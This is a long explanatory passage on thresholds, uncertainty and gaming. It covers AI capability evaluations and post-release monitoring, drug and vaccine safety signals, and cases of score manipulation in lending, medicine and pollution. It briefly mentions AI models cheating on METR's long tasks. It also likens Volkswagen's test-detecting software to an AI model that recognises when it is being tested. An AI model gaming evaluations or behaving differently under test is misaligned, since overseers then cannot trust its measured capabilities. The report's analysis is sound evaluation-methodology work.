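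The other problem is a shortage of hard tasks. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours. When it excluded attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so little constrained the top of the curve. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based mainly on scores OpenAI had supplied from other tests and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well have been sound, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it. The trend is also weak evidence against a sudden jump in ability, which is one of the things a capability test should detect.

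A test can stop discriminating well before models reach a perfect score. HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, is not a test of dangerous abilities, but OpenAI's figures illustrate the problem clearly:

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 60.5 |

Both tests score answers out of 100, with an adjustment for length. On HealthBench alone, the three models look equally good. OpenAI believes HealthBench is close to the point where the remaining differences are mostly noise. It has found that gains on the newer Professional version predict gains on other tests much better than gains on HealthBench do.

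A guard band doesn't help with a saturated test, because every new model would score inside the band or above it. The test may still establish that a model has passed a low threshold, but it can't show whether the model has also passed a higher one. The developer needs a harder test for that. As with the new equations for heart disease, the old cutoff no longer applies, so the developer has to work out what a given score on the new test means.

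### From test tasks to real harm

In February 2026, researchers published two studies of novices using AI for biology, with different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). If a developer had set its threshold at a doubling of the odds, this study would have placed the models clearly above it, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would not have settled whether they were above or below it.

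The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working in a laboratory, because the studies also differed in their participants and tasks. In one exception among the computer-based tests, people with AI scored 0.53 on a set of long virology questions and people without it scored 0.58, a difference that may be due to chance.

Hong and colleagues describe obstacles that a written test would miss. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could quickly eliminate these errors.

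The laboratory trial also differed from a real attack in ways that probably made success easier than it would be for a real novice. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the steps as separate tasks instead of one continuous project. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial limited to novices could therefore miss the people for whom AI makes the largest difference.

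For common kinds of unwanted behaviour, developers can measure how well tests predict a model's behaviour after release. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model write new replies in past ChatGPT conversations and counted how many broke its rules. From this it predicted that about 9 in 100,000 of Sol's replies would violate its harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI applied it to the older GPT-5.5 and compared the results with what that model had done in use. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. This kind of calibration works because millions of conversations contain enough violations to count, but no developer can do the same for biological attacks.

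A precise threshold can hide this gap. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared company policies from 2025. Most thresholds were descriptions in words, but xAI had specified that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A developer can use confidence bounds to check compliance with a numerical limit like this. But the institute found that xAI had not tied the limit to any threat scenario, so even an exact measurement would not show how much harm a model just below the limit could cause.

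### A safety margin without a number

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to allow for several of these errors by including a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must account for weak elicitation, improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, and the possibility that someone bypasses the safeguards. Signatories must describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margins should be.

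A deployment decision can depend on how many points a model would gain from better tools after release. Suppose a model scores 60 on a test, with a standard error of 4, and the threshold is 80. A guard band for sampling error lowers the cutoff to about 73, so the model passes. A later gain of 10 points would leave it below the threshold, but a gain of 25 would put it above. The developer can calculate the guard band, but nobody has measured the gain from better tools.

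Anthropic had the same problem with the sixfold buffer it dropped in 2024. Developers could instead agree on a conventional factor, as toxicologists do when they divide a dose by 10, but unlike a tenth of a dose, a tenth of a test score has no clear meaning.

The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which may be a better starting point. A developer could retest its older models with the latest tools and record how much their scores rise. If most had gained less than 15 points in the year after release, 15 points would be a defensible first margin for the next model. The estimate would be based on few models, and a new technique could produce a larger gain than any before it, but outsiders could at least check the reasoning.

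In the meantime, the Code's requirements are meant to reduce the error. Testers must use state-of-the-art elicitation and must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. Signatories must also keep assessing a model after release, with simpler tests at points they choose in advance.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw access if test scores rise, so retesting is a more practical response to later improvement than a large margin. If people can download the model, the developer can still retest it but can't recall the copies. It therefore has to allow for later improvement before release, when it has the least evidence about how large the improvement will be.

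## Screening weak signals in drug-safety monitoring

Drug regulators also approve products before anyone knows all the harms they cause. A side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of appearing at least once in a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people. After approval, regulators therefore collect reports from anyone who suspects a drug has caused a problem. In the United States, reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients but compulsory for manufacturers.

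The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) EudraVigilance database is one of the largest collections of such reports. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), it holds 31.2 million reports about nearly 17.9 million cases, and almost 1.8 million of the reports arrived in 2025. Nobody could study them all individually, so software searches for drugs and medical events that are reported together unusually often. Such a pair may be a safety signal, a hint of harm strong enough to investigate.

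### The proportional reporting ratio

These databases do not record how many people took each drug, so analysts cannot calculate the risk of an event from them. They compare shares of reports instead. Suppose a database contains 400 reports about one drug, 12 of which describe liver failure:

| | Liver failure | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 600 | 99,400 | 100,000 |

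The proportional reporting ratio is

$$\frac{12/400}{600/100{,}000} = \frac{3\%}{0.6\%} = 5$$

A ratio of five means that liver failure makes up five times as large a share of this drug's reports as of other drugs' reports, not that the drug multiplies the risk of liver failure by five. If 800 more patients reported nausea from the drug, the share would fall to 12 in 1,200 and the ratio to 1.7, even though just as many patients would have had liver failure. Some analysts instead use the reporting odds ratio, which divides 12/388 by 600/99,400 and gives almost the same answer, 5.1.

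A common rule flags a pair if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least 3 reports, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the drug and the event were unrelated, and a value of 4 is close to the usual 5% significance level. In the example it is about 38, so the pair easily qualifies. In an early trial on 15 drugs newly marketed in Britain, this rule flagged 481 pairs. About 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the disease being treated, and 17% needed further evaluation.

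Small counts cause many false alarms, because a single report can produce a high ratio if the event is rare. Bayesian methods reduce this problem by pulling ratios towards 1 when there is little data. A simple version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number:

| Reports observed | Reports expected | Simple ratio | Ratio after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.1 |
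| 3 | 0.6 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 5 | 4.3 |
| 120 | 24 | 5 | 4.9 |

The information component is the base-2 logarithm of the shrunken ratio. A second Bayesian method uses the whole database to estimate how much to shrink each ratio. *Androgenetic alopecia drugs and male infertility* lists the usual cutoffs, which are a lower bound above 0 for the information component (equivalent to a ratio of 1) and a lower bound above 2 for the second method. That study counts a signal only if a pair also meets the three conditions of the simpler rule. The disadvantage of Bayesian methods, according to *Gender and age variations in neuropsychiatric adverse events of cetirizine and levocetirizine*, is that they may detect a real harm later.

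### Which rule works best

*Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases* (Candore, Juhlin and colleagues, 2015) tested 15 rules on 220 products in seven databases. It used a list of known side effects to measure each rule's sensitivity and its precision, which is the share of its flags that were on the list. No rule was best everywhere. Performance depended heavily on the threshold, but the choice between the ratio and its Bayesian alternatives had little effect on the achievable performance. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* reports, from what appears to be the same comparison, that rules that caught more of the known harms often had lower precision.

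When a rule flags a real but undiscovered side effect, the test unavoidably counts the flag as a false positive, because the side effect isn't on the list. The measured precision may therefore be too low, but the comparison between rules is still useful.

Candore and colleagues also found that every method becomes less precise as a drug gets older. One likely reason is that doctors discover the more obvious side effects early, so fewer of the remaining drug-event pairs are real side effects. A falling base rate has the same effect in disease screening. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) suggests that regulators might use different thresholds for old and new drugs.

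In a retrospective test of ratio screening, EMA flagged a drug-event pair if it had at least three reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval was above 1. For the invented liver-failure example, the interval runs from about 2.8 to 8.8. Raising the required lower bound to 2 would reduce false alarms but could miss a drug that increases the risk of heart attacks by half, a serious harm if millions of people took it. In its guideline, EMA therefore prefers to limit false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher lower bound.

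Some events are too serious to leave to a statistical rule. EMA's *Signal management* explains that the agency keeps a list of serious conditions that drugs often cause, and that its staff pay special attention to reports of them regardless of the ratio.

### From a signal to a decision

A regulator can start a drug review on weak evidence because an unnecessary review takes only some staff time. If missing a real harm is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary review, a review is justified under the treatment-threshold formula whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. The same regulator might want a probability above 50% before withdrawing a useful drug. If it withdrew the drug over 12 reports, the company would have good reason to object, and patients would lose a treatment that may be safe.

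EMA's figures for 2025 show how much the successive stages filter out:

| Stage | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,765,581 |
| Potential signals that EMA staff reviewed | 1,201 |
| Signals that the safety committee assessed | 60 |
| Recommended changes to a drug's product information | 26 |
| Formal reviews of a product (referrals) | 1 |

EMA staff sent 33 of their 1,201 potential signals (about 1 in 36) to the committee, which also assessed 27 from national regulators. By the end of the year, the committee had reached an outcome for 39 of these 60 signals. About two-thirds of those 39 led to new product information, and 12 needed only routine monitoring. The only referral concerned a chikungunya vaccine and followed reports of older people who needed hospital treatment. None of the 60 signals had led directly to a withdrawal.

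Under EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), staff validate a signal by reading the case reports and asking whether the evidence justifies further analysis. They check whether the event followed the drug, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether another illness could explain it. An assigned expert or national regulator then has 30 days to decide whether the signal should go to the committee.

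The committee sets priorities by how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people take the drug and what other treatments exist. If it needs more evidence, companies usually have two months to supply data, and the committee takes another two months to assess them. It can recommend no action, a new warning, a further study or urgent restrictions. Regulators can act before this process ends if patients need protection sooner, and companies must report the most urgent problems within three working days.

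Companies have contributed little by searching the same database themselves. In a pilot that ran from February 2018 until EMA ended it in 2025, they sent regulators 61 separate notifications of signals. Regulators considered 13 of them valid and confirmed one. The law no longer requires these notifications.

### Semaglutide and suicidal thoughts

In July 2023, EMA began investigating whether semaglutide and liraglutide, used for diabetes and weight loss, could cause suicidal thoughts. According to *Risk of suicidal thoughts with popular weight-loss drugs being investigated* (Murez, 2023), the review began with three case reports from Iceland, two describing suicidal thoughts and one describing thoughts of self-injury. EMA's safety committee took up the signal at its meeting of 3–6 July and soon extended the review to related drugs.

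EMA (2023) had found about 150 possible cases by then, over more than 20 million patient-years of use. If only 1% of patients had suicidal thoughts each year for unrelated reasons, there would have been more than 200,000 cases. The 150 reports were too small a fraction of that to show whether the drugs had raised or lowered the total.

EMA had expected to finish in November 2023, but that month the committee asked the manufacturers for more data. In April 2024, the committee concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link and that the product information needed no change. EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024) describes two studies of electronic health records that supported this decision, one of them EMA's own. The manufacturers had to keep monitoring the issue.

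*Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* found disproportionate reporting of suicidal thoughts with semaglutide, even in comparison with two other diabetes drugs, and the signal met the usual statistical criteria. But health records are better evidence on causation because researchers can use them to compare how often the event occurs in people who take the drug and in people who take something else.

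American regulators later reached a similar conclusion. On 13 January 2026, the FDA (2026) asked companies to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts from the labels of some weight-loss versions because it judged the warning unsupported. European patients had gone without a warning while regulators investigated, whereas American patients had seen one. An unsupported warning may discourage people from taking a drug that would help them.

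### Missing reports and publicity

Doctors and patients don't report most suspected side effects. This may not distort the ratio if they underreport all drugs and events equally. If they reported half as often, the 12 reports in the invented example would become 6 of 200, and the 600 would become 300 of 50,000. The ratio would still be 5, but with fewer reports the problem would take longer to detect.

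Uneven reporting distorts the ratio. Suppose 3 of the 500 reports for a harmless drug are of liver failure, the same 0.6% seen with other drugs. A news story then prompts nine more patients to report liver failure. The drug now has 12 such reports among 509, its ratio is 3.9, and it meets the common rule.

Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, studied this effect in reports to the FDA. Panic attacks rose from 6.7 per 10,000 semaglutide reports in 2018–2022 to 42.0 in 2023–2024, after the European investigation had drawn attention to the drug's possible psychiatric effects. The researchers compared semaglutide with dulaglutide, a similar diabetes drug:

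| Analysis | Reporting odds ratio for panic attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reports, 2018–2024 | 5.08 | 3.32–7.78 |
| Adjusted for age, sex and reason for taking the drug | 2.82 | 1.74–4.56 |
| Adjusted, reports before July 2023 only | 1.38 | 0.69–2.75 |

The first adjustment matters because people taking a drug to lose weight may differ from people taking it for diabetes. The last row is consistent with publicity having caused much of the remaining signal, but its interval includes a doubling, so it doesn't rule out an effect of semaglutide. Melamed and colleagues found no consistent increase in panic attacks or anxiety in randomised trials and studies of health records, which are stronger evidence.

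Publicity may also explain some differences between drugs. *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide* (Scavone, Cerasuolo and colleagues, 2026) found that the odds of a report concerning suicide or self-injury were 2.7 times as high for semaglutide as for tirzepatide, a newer weight-loss drug. EMA's 2023 review named semaglutide but not tirzepatide. The study also had to exclude about 41% of the original reports because they did not give the reason for taking the drug.

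Publicity about one drug can also hide harm caused by another. In the liver-failure example, suppose publicity about a different drug prompts 1,400 reports of liver failure. The share among all other drugs rises from 0.6% to about 2%, and the ratio for the first drug falls from 5 to 1.5. The first drug no longer meets the common rule, although its own reports haven't changed.

### Repeated looks at vaccine data

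Vaccine regulators need quick answers because a campaign can reach millions of people within weeks. Where possible, they use medical records that show who received the vaccine and who later fell ill, which solves the problem of unknown exposure. *Methods for safety signal detection in healthcare databases* (Arnaud et al., 2017) identifies fifteen methods for searching such records. Some are sequential tests, which let analysts check repeatedly as data accumulate.

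An ordinary test is unsuitable for this. If a vaccine is harmless, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when an analyst uses it once. Each further look gives chance another opportunity to produce one:

| Looks at the accumulating data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |

By these standard figures for equally spaced looks, an analyst who checks a harmless vaccine every week for a year has almost a one-in-three chance of raising a false alarm. The chance would rise faster if each look used entirely new data, reaching 40% after ten looks.

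The maximised sequential probability ratio test corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence at every look. Let $c$ be the number of events observed so far and $\mu$ the number expected if the vaccine adds no risk. When $c$ is larger than $\mu$, the test statistic is

$$c \ln\!\left(\frac{c}{\mu}\right) - (c - \mu)$$

This compares how well the data fit two explanations. One is that the vaccine adds no risk, and the other is that it multiplies the risk by $c/\mu$, the value that fits the data best. The word "maximised" refers to the choice of this value.

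Before starting, the analysts decide how long to monitor, for instance long enough to expect 10 events without any added risk. They then choose a critical value that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period to 5%. In this example the value is about 3.5, so an alarm requires the data to be roughly 32 times as probable under the best-fitting risk as under no added risk.

Suppose analysts have seen 9 events when they expected 4. An ordinary one-sided test would raise an alarm, because a harmless vaccine would produce 9 or more events only about 2% of the time. The sequential statistic is

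$$9 \ln\!\left(\frac{9}{4}\right) - 5 \approx 2.3$$

which is too low. It would take 11 events to pass the critical value. The correction can therefore delay the detection of a real harm, in exchange for fewer false alarms.

It also depends on a good estimate of the expected number of events. If analysts expect 4 events and observe 11, the statistic is 4.1, but if they should have expected 6, the correct value is only 1.7. No correction for repeated looks can fix this error, so analysts still have to check a signal against other data.

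In January 2023, one of the American health agencies' monitoring systems flagged a possible link between the updated Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine and strokes in people aged 65 and over. Other databases, including one covering Medicare patients, showed no similar increase. The agencies published the signal but did not change their advice on vaccination.

### Monitoring AI models after release

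AI developers and regulators could use the same stages for harms that people report after a model's release. A few similar complaints would prompt a review, stronger evidence would lead to restrictions, and only a well-supported finding of serious harm would lead to withdrawal. This works best for harms that users can recognise, such as dangerous medical advice. A patient usually knows which drug they took, but the victim of a cyberattack may not know whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model. Laws requiring developers to report serious incidents don't solve this, because a developer may not know about the attack either.

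Reporting ratios are also harder to interpret for AI than for drugs. A regulator could compare the share of one model's incident reports that concern fraud with the share for other models. But there are few models to compare, people use them for different purposes, and developers change them often. A widely publicised incident would probably prompt many more reports about that model, as happened with semaglutide.

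Usage monitoring has an important advantage over voluntary reports. A developer that runs a model on its own servers knows how many conversations take place, so it can calculate rates. It can also screen in stages. Suppose 10 million conversations take place in a day and 100 are dangerous. These figures, and the accuracy of the two automatic filters, are invented:

| Stage | Dangerous conversations remaining | Safe conversations remaining | Share that are dangerous |
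|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After a fast filter (90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity) | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After a slower filter (90% sensitivity, 99% specificity) | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Staff then have 181 conversations to read. If the developer blocked accounts after the first filter, more than 99% of the conversations that triggered a block would be safe. After the second filter, the developer could reasonably restrict the most worrying accounts while staff investigate, much as drug regulators can act before an assessment is complete. The calculation assumes that the two filters make unrelated errors. If both wrongly flag the same kinds of safe conversation, the second filter removes fewer false alarms and staff have more to read.

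A developer that checks daily for a rise in dangerous requests needs to correct for repeated testing. Otherwise it will eventually find an apparent increase even if nothing has changed.

This approach depends on being able to act later. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall the copies or see how people use them. Incident reports can still inform warnings, defences and decisions about the next model, but they come too late to undo this release.

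Severe harms raise a different problem, even for a model that the developer controls. Requiring at least three reports would be absurd for an attack that kills thousands of people. A sequential test could respond to the first such attack, but only after the harm had happened. If only 0.01 attacks were expected, one attack would give a statistic of 3.6, just above the critical value in the vaccine example.

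A period without incident provides little reassurance either. If catastrophes occur at random at a constant average rate of three a year, there is still a 5% chance of a year without one. The 95% upper bound after one catastrophe-free year is therefore three a year, far above any rate a regulator would accept. Ruling out a rate above one per century at the same confidence level would take about 300 catastrophe-free years with the same model and safeguards.

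Developers can get earlier evidence by counting less severe events, such as the times their filters block an attempt to get help with a pathogen. A sharp rise could trigger stricter safeguards before anyone succeeds. But the count includes only attempts the developer detects, and nobody has enough data to estimate how many blocked attempts correspond to one successful attack.

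## How people game thresholds

When a decision depends on whether a count or score crosses a threshold, someone usually gains by changing the number, which makes it harder to interpret. The incentive is strongest for people just on the wrong side of the threshold, because a small change in their score reverses the decision.

Loan officers at a large European bank had an incentive to get applicants past a rating cutoff. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications made to the bank between May 2008 and June 2010 in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*. The bank's software rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 and rejected anyone rated worse than the cutoff. Officers earned a fee for each loan, plus a little more if the customer had a better rating. The average fee was about 20 times the extra payment for one notch, so officers gained far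 more from a one-notch improvement that moved an applicant past the cutoff than from one anywhere else.

Officers could not overrule the software, but they could change an applicant's data and request a new rating. In May 2009, when the cutoff was 11, one applicant for a €4,000 loan had debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, which gave a rating of 12. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the rating improved to 11. The officer then entered debts of €19,000, saw the application fail again, changed the figure back to €10,000 and made the loan.

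Some officers may simply have been correcting mistakes. But the bank tightened its cutoff from 14 to 11 in January 2009, and the extra attempts moved with it:

| | Cutoff at 14 | Cutoff at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts if the first rating just passed | 2.09 | 1.93 |
| Average attempts if the first rating failed by one notch | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Defaults within a year at the cutoff rating, after one or two attempts | 7.09% | 7.83% |
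| Defaults within a year at the cutoff rating, after more attempts | 12.15% | 10.11% |

Among loans with the same final rating, those that took more than two attempts defaulted more often, and the difference was significant only at the cutoff. If officers had been correcting honest mistakes, these loans should have defaulted about as often as the others. Defaults were also more common when officers made their changes quickly, or when they lowered the costs and debts recorded for a customer. An officer can leave out a debt, but needs a document to add income. A later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

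### Looking for bunching

Berg and colleagues could see every attempt because one of the bank's systems had stored them all, which most officers didn't know. Researchers usually have only the final scores. They look for bunching, an unusual number of cases just on the favourable side of a cutoff. Suppose a high blood-pressure diagnosis requires a reading of at least 140, and clinics record these invented numbers of patients:

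| Reading | Expected from a smooth curve | Recorded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 | 520 | 610 | +90 |
| 139 | 500 | 650 | +150 |
| 140 | 480 | 290 | −190 |
| 141 | 460 | 410 | −50 |

There are 240 more readings than expected just below the cutoff and 240 fewer just above it, which suggests that someone moved readings from above the cutoff to below it. A common test, published by the economist Justin McCrary in 2008, fits a separate curve to the counts on each side of the cutoff and checks whether the two curves meet there. Researchers can also compare the gap at the cutoff with gaps at other scores, since some irregularity is normal.

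Rounding can create a false jump in the number of cases at a threshold. British doctors used to round most blood-pressure readings to a number ending in zero, which would put many extra patients at exactly 140. By the end of one ten-year set of records, only about a quarter of readings ended in zero.

Even real bunching may be harmless. *Discretion in Clinical Decision Making* (Boone, 2025) examined the records of 619,907 patients in Chile, where the cutoff for high blood pressure is 140/90. Up to 62% of the results expected just above the cutoff appeared just below it instead. But the affected patients had a lower cardiovascular risk, so doctors seem to have used their judgement to avoid false positives. To distinguish judgement from gaming, researchers need to know what happened to the people whose scores changed, such as whether they defaulted more often, as the bank's borrowers did.

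### What British doctors did about a stricter target

People can improve a score by reducing the risk, by changing how they measure so that the reading is wrong, or by changing what they measure so that the reading is correct but unrepresentative. British family doctors responded to a stricter blood-pressure target in several of these ways at once.

About a quarter of these doctors' income depended on quality targets, according to Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2007), in *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract*. Records of 107,148 patients show what changed when one blood-pressure target became stricter:

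| Response | Change in percentage points | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing blood-pressure drugs | +1.2 | Real improvement |
| Measuring again after a first reading that missed the target | +8.8 | More careful measurement, or trying for a pass |
| Exempting patients from the reported figures | +0.8 | Changing what is measured |
| Recording a patient as exactly on target | +3.1, to 16.6% | Partly changing the measurement |

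Repeat measurements can raise or lower the chance of meeting a target, depending on what the doctor records. In the earlier blood-pressure example, a patient with a true average of 146 had a 23% chance of a single reading below 140. If the target is below 140 and the doctor takes up to three readings, stopping as soon as one passes, the chance rises to 54%. If the doctor always takes three and records the average, the chance falls to 10%.

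People also prefer numbers just below a line for reasons other than money. In a trial where patients measured and reported their own blood pressure at home, an alert went off at 135/85. Patients reported 134 and 84 more often than expected, although the effect was too small to matter clinically.

Clinics can also improve their scores by shedding sicker patients. *Gaming and Effort in Performance Pay*, by Bertuzzi, Eliason and colleagues, examines American dialysis clinics whose payments depend on quality scores. Patients who would have lowered a clinic's score were 14% to 72% more likely to move to another clinic, and many of these moves appeared to be involuntary. Under some conditions, the clinics also worked harder to improve care. A rise in the average score could therefore reflect better treatment, the loss of sicker patients, or both.

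### The dispute over a credit score of 620

A jump at a cutoff can also be hard to interpret when several institutions use the same number. American mortgage lenders rely on FICO scores, where a higher score means a lower risk of default. In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, advised particular caution with borrowers who scored below 620.

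*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) used this cutoff to study securitization, in which lenders sell their loans to investors in bundles. It examined more than a million subprime home loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold. Among loans with little documentation of the borrower's income and assets, about twice as many were just above 620 as just below it. Those just above defaulted more often within two years, though they should have been slightly safer. The difference was 10% to 25% of the average default rate, which was 5%.

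Keys and colleagues concluded that investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers with credit scores above 620, so lenders screened those loans less carefully. A lender that expects to sell a loan has little reason to check whether the borrower's job is secure, since investors see only the score and other recorded facts. The researchers thought it unlikely that borrowers had manipulated their own scores, because raising a score usually takes three to six months. They also found no significant jump in defaults at a similar cutoff of 600 for fully documented loans, where lenders had less to gain from further checks.

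Bubb and Kaufman (2014) offer a different explanation in *Securitization and moral hazard*. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had addressed their advice to lenders and built the cutoffs into software that much of the industry used. Lenders therefore checked applicants below 620 more carefully, whether or not they expected to sell the loan.

A lender can have good reasons to review only applicants above a risk threshold. Suppose a closer review costs 2% of the loan and catches half of the applicants who would default, and a default loses the whole loan. The review is then worthwhile only if the chance of default is above 4%. Among applicants just above that threshold, the review reduces the default rate on the resulting loans to about 2%, while about 4% of the unreviewed loans just below it default. The borrowers who looked slightly safer therefore default more often, even though no one has manipulated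 anything.

To decide between the explanations, Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans lenders had kept. In their main sample, from 2003 to 2007, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from 23.2%. The share of loans that lenders sold hardly changed, falling by 0.6 points. Keys and colleagues had counted only sold loans, so they couldn't tell whether lenders made more loans at 620 or found them easier to sell. If a lender makes 100 loans at 619 and 200 at 620, and sells 90% of each, the number sold doubles even though each loan is equally easy to sell.

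Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private investors would. Bubb and Kaufman found that at least 18% of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. The jump in defaults at 620 also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after private securitization had shut down.

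The two sides also disagree about the effects of laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey. Keys and colleagues report that the jump in the number of loans shrank while the laws were in force and returned soon after their repeal. They attribute this to changes in how easily lenders could sell loans. Bubb and Kaufman point out that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, and they found no effect of the laws on the share of loans sold.

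Bubb and Kaufman have the better explanation of the cutoff, since the jump in defaults at 620 appears where the share of loans sold does not change. The jump therefore can't measure the effect of securitization, which may still have done harm. On both accounts, lenders screened applicants above 620 less carefully. When a score determines how closely someone examines a case, a case that scores just well enough to avoid close examination may be riskier than one that scores slightly worse.

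### A model that changes the behaviour it predicts

The failure of models that predict default is better evidence that selling loans affected lending. Suppose half the applicants with the same credit score have secure jobs and a 2% chance of default, and the rest have insecure jobs and a 10% chance. A careful lender makes loans only to people with secure jobs, so a model built from its records predicts a 2% risk for this score. If lenders stop asking about jobs, both groups get loans and the default rate rises to 6%. Every borrower's score is still accurate, but the model now understates the risk by two-thirds.

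*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) found this pattern in subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. In an earlier version of the study, the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. By 2006, lenders were apparently ignoring most other information. A model built from loans made up to 2000 predicted too few defaults on later loans, especially for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, for whom the missing information mattered most.

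Falling house prices explain part of the error, but about half of it remained in an analysis that accounted for house prices and updated the model as new data arrived. The model also predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were still rising. Default models have also failed in periods with almost no private securitization, so lenders' incentives are only one possible cause. An institution that starts using a score to make decisions needs to keep checking the score's calibration, because the old data come from a time when people had less reason to care about it.

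### Clean air on test days

Pollution monitors can give correct readings and still mislead if people know when they operate. Many American monitors for airborne particles run only one day in six, on a schedule the EPA publishes a year in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these monitors on days when they ran and days when they didn't.

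Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had been close to the legal standard, and almost disappeared when its air had recently been good. There was no gap at sites monitored daily, and the gap disappeared when a monitor was retired. Since pollution fell on monitored days instead of shifting to the days in between, Zou concludes that polluters made occasional short-term cuts when the risk of a violation was high.

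Local governments may have helped coordinate these cuts, because the penalties fall on whole counties. On days when the monitors were running, cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. The average cut in pollution is small, but it can matter near the limit. If a 1.6% cut applied equally to the official readings, a county with a true average of 15.1 micrograms per cubic metre would report about 14.9 and meet a standard of 15.

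In September 2015, the EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed software in some of its diesel cars that could recognise an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. During a test, the cars ran their pollution controls fully, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory instruments worked correctly, and repeating the test would have given the same low readings. The same problem arises if an AI model can tell when someone is testing it. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving on ordinary roads.

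In China, the air pollution readings themselves were often wrong. City officials ran the monitors, and their superiors judged these officials partly on the results. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) found that reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately after the central government introduced automatic monitoring, and stayed higher. If the new readings were correct, the old ones had hidden about a quarter of the pollution. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that the false figures had kept people from protecting themselves.

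### Allowing for gaming when setting the cutoff

If an institution expects people to inflate their scores, it can make the cutoff stricter. Moritz Hardt and colleagues analysed this problem in *Strategic Classification* (2016). In their model, the institution first announces its rule, and people then change their scores if the benefit outweighs the effort and expense. The institution should therefore choose the rule that works best after people have responded to it.

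Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the lender wants to accept those with at least 60. A loan is worth £1,000 to each applicant. Raising the score by one point costs £100 and does not reduce the risk of default. An applicant will therefore pay for up to 10 extra points if they are enough to get the loan.

| Cutoff | Who is willing to game | Good applicants accepted | Bad applicants accepted | Spent on gaming |
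|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Nobody | 400 | 0 | £0 |
| 60 | Everyone | 400 | 100 | £50,000 |
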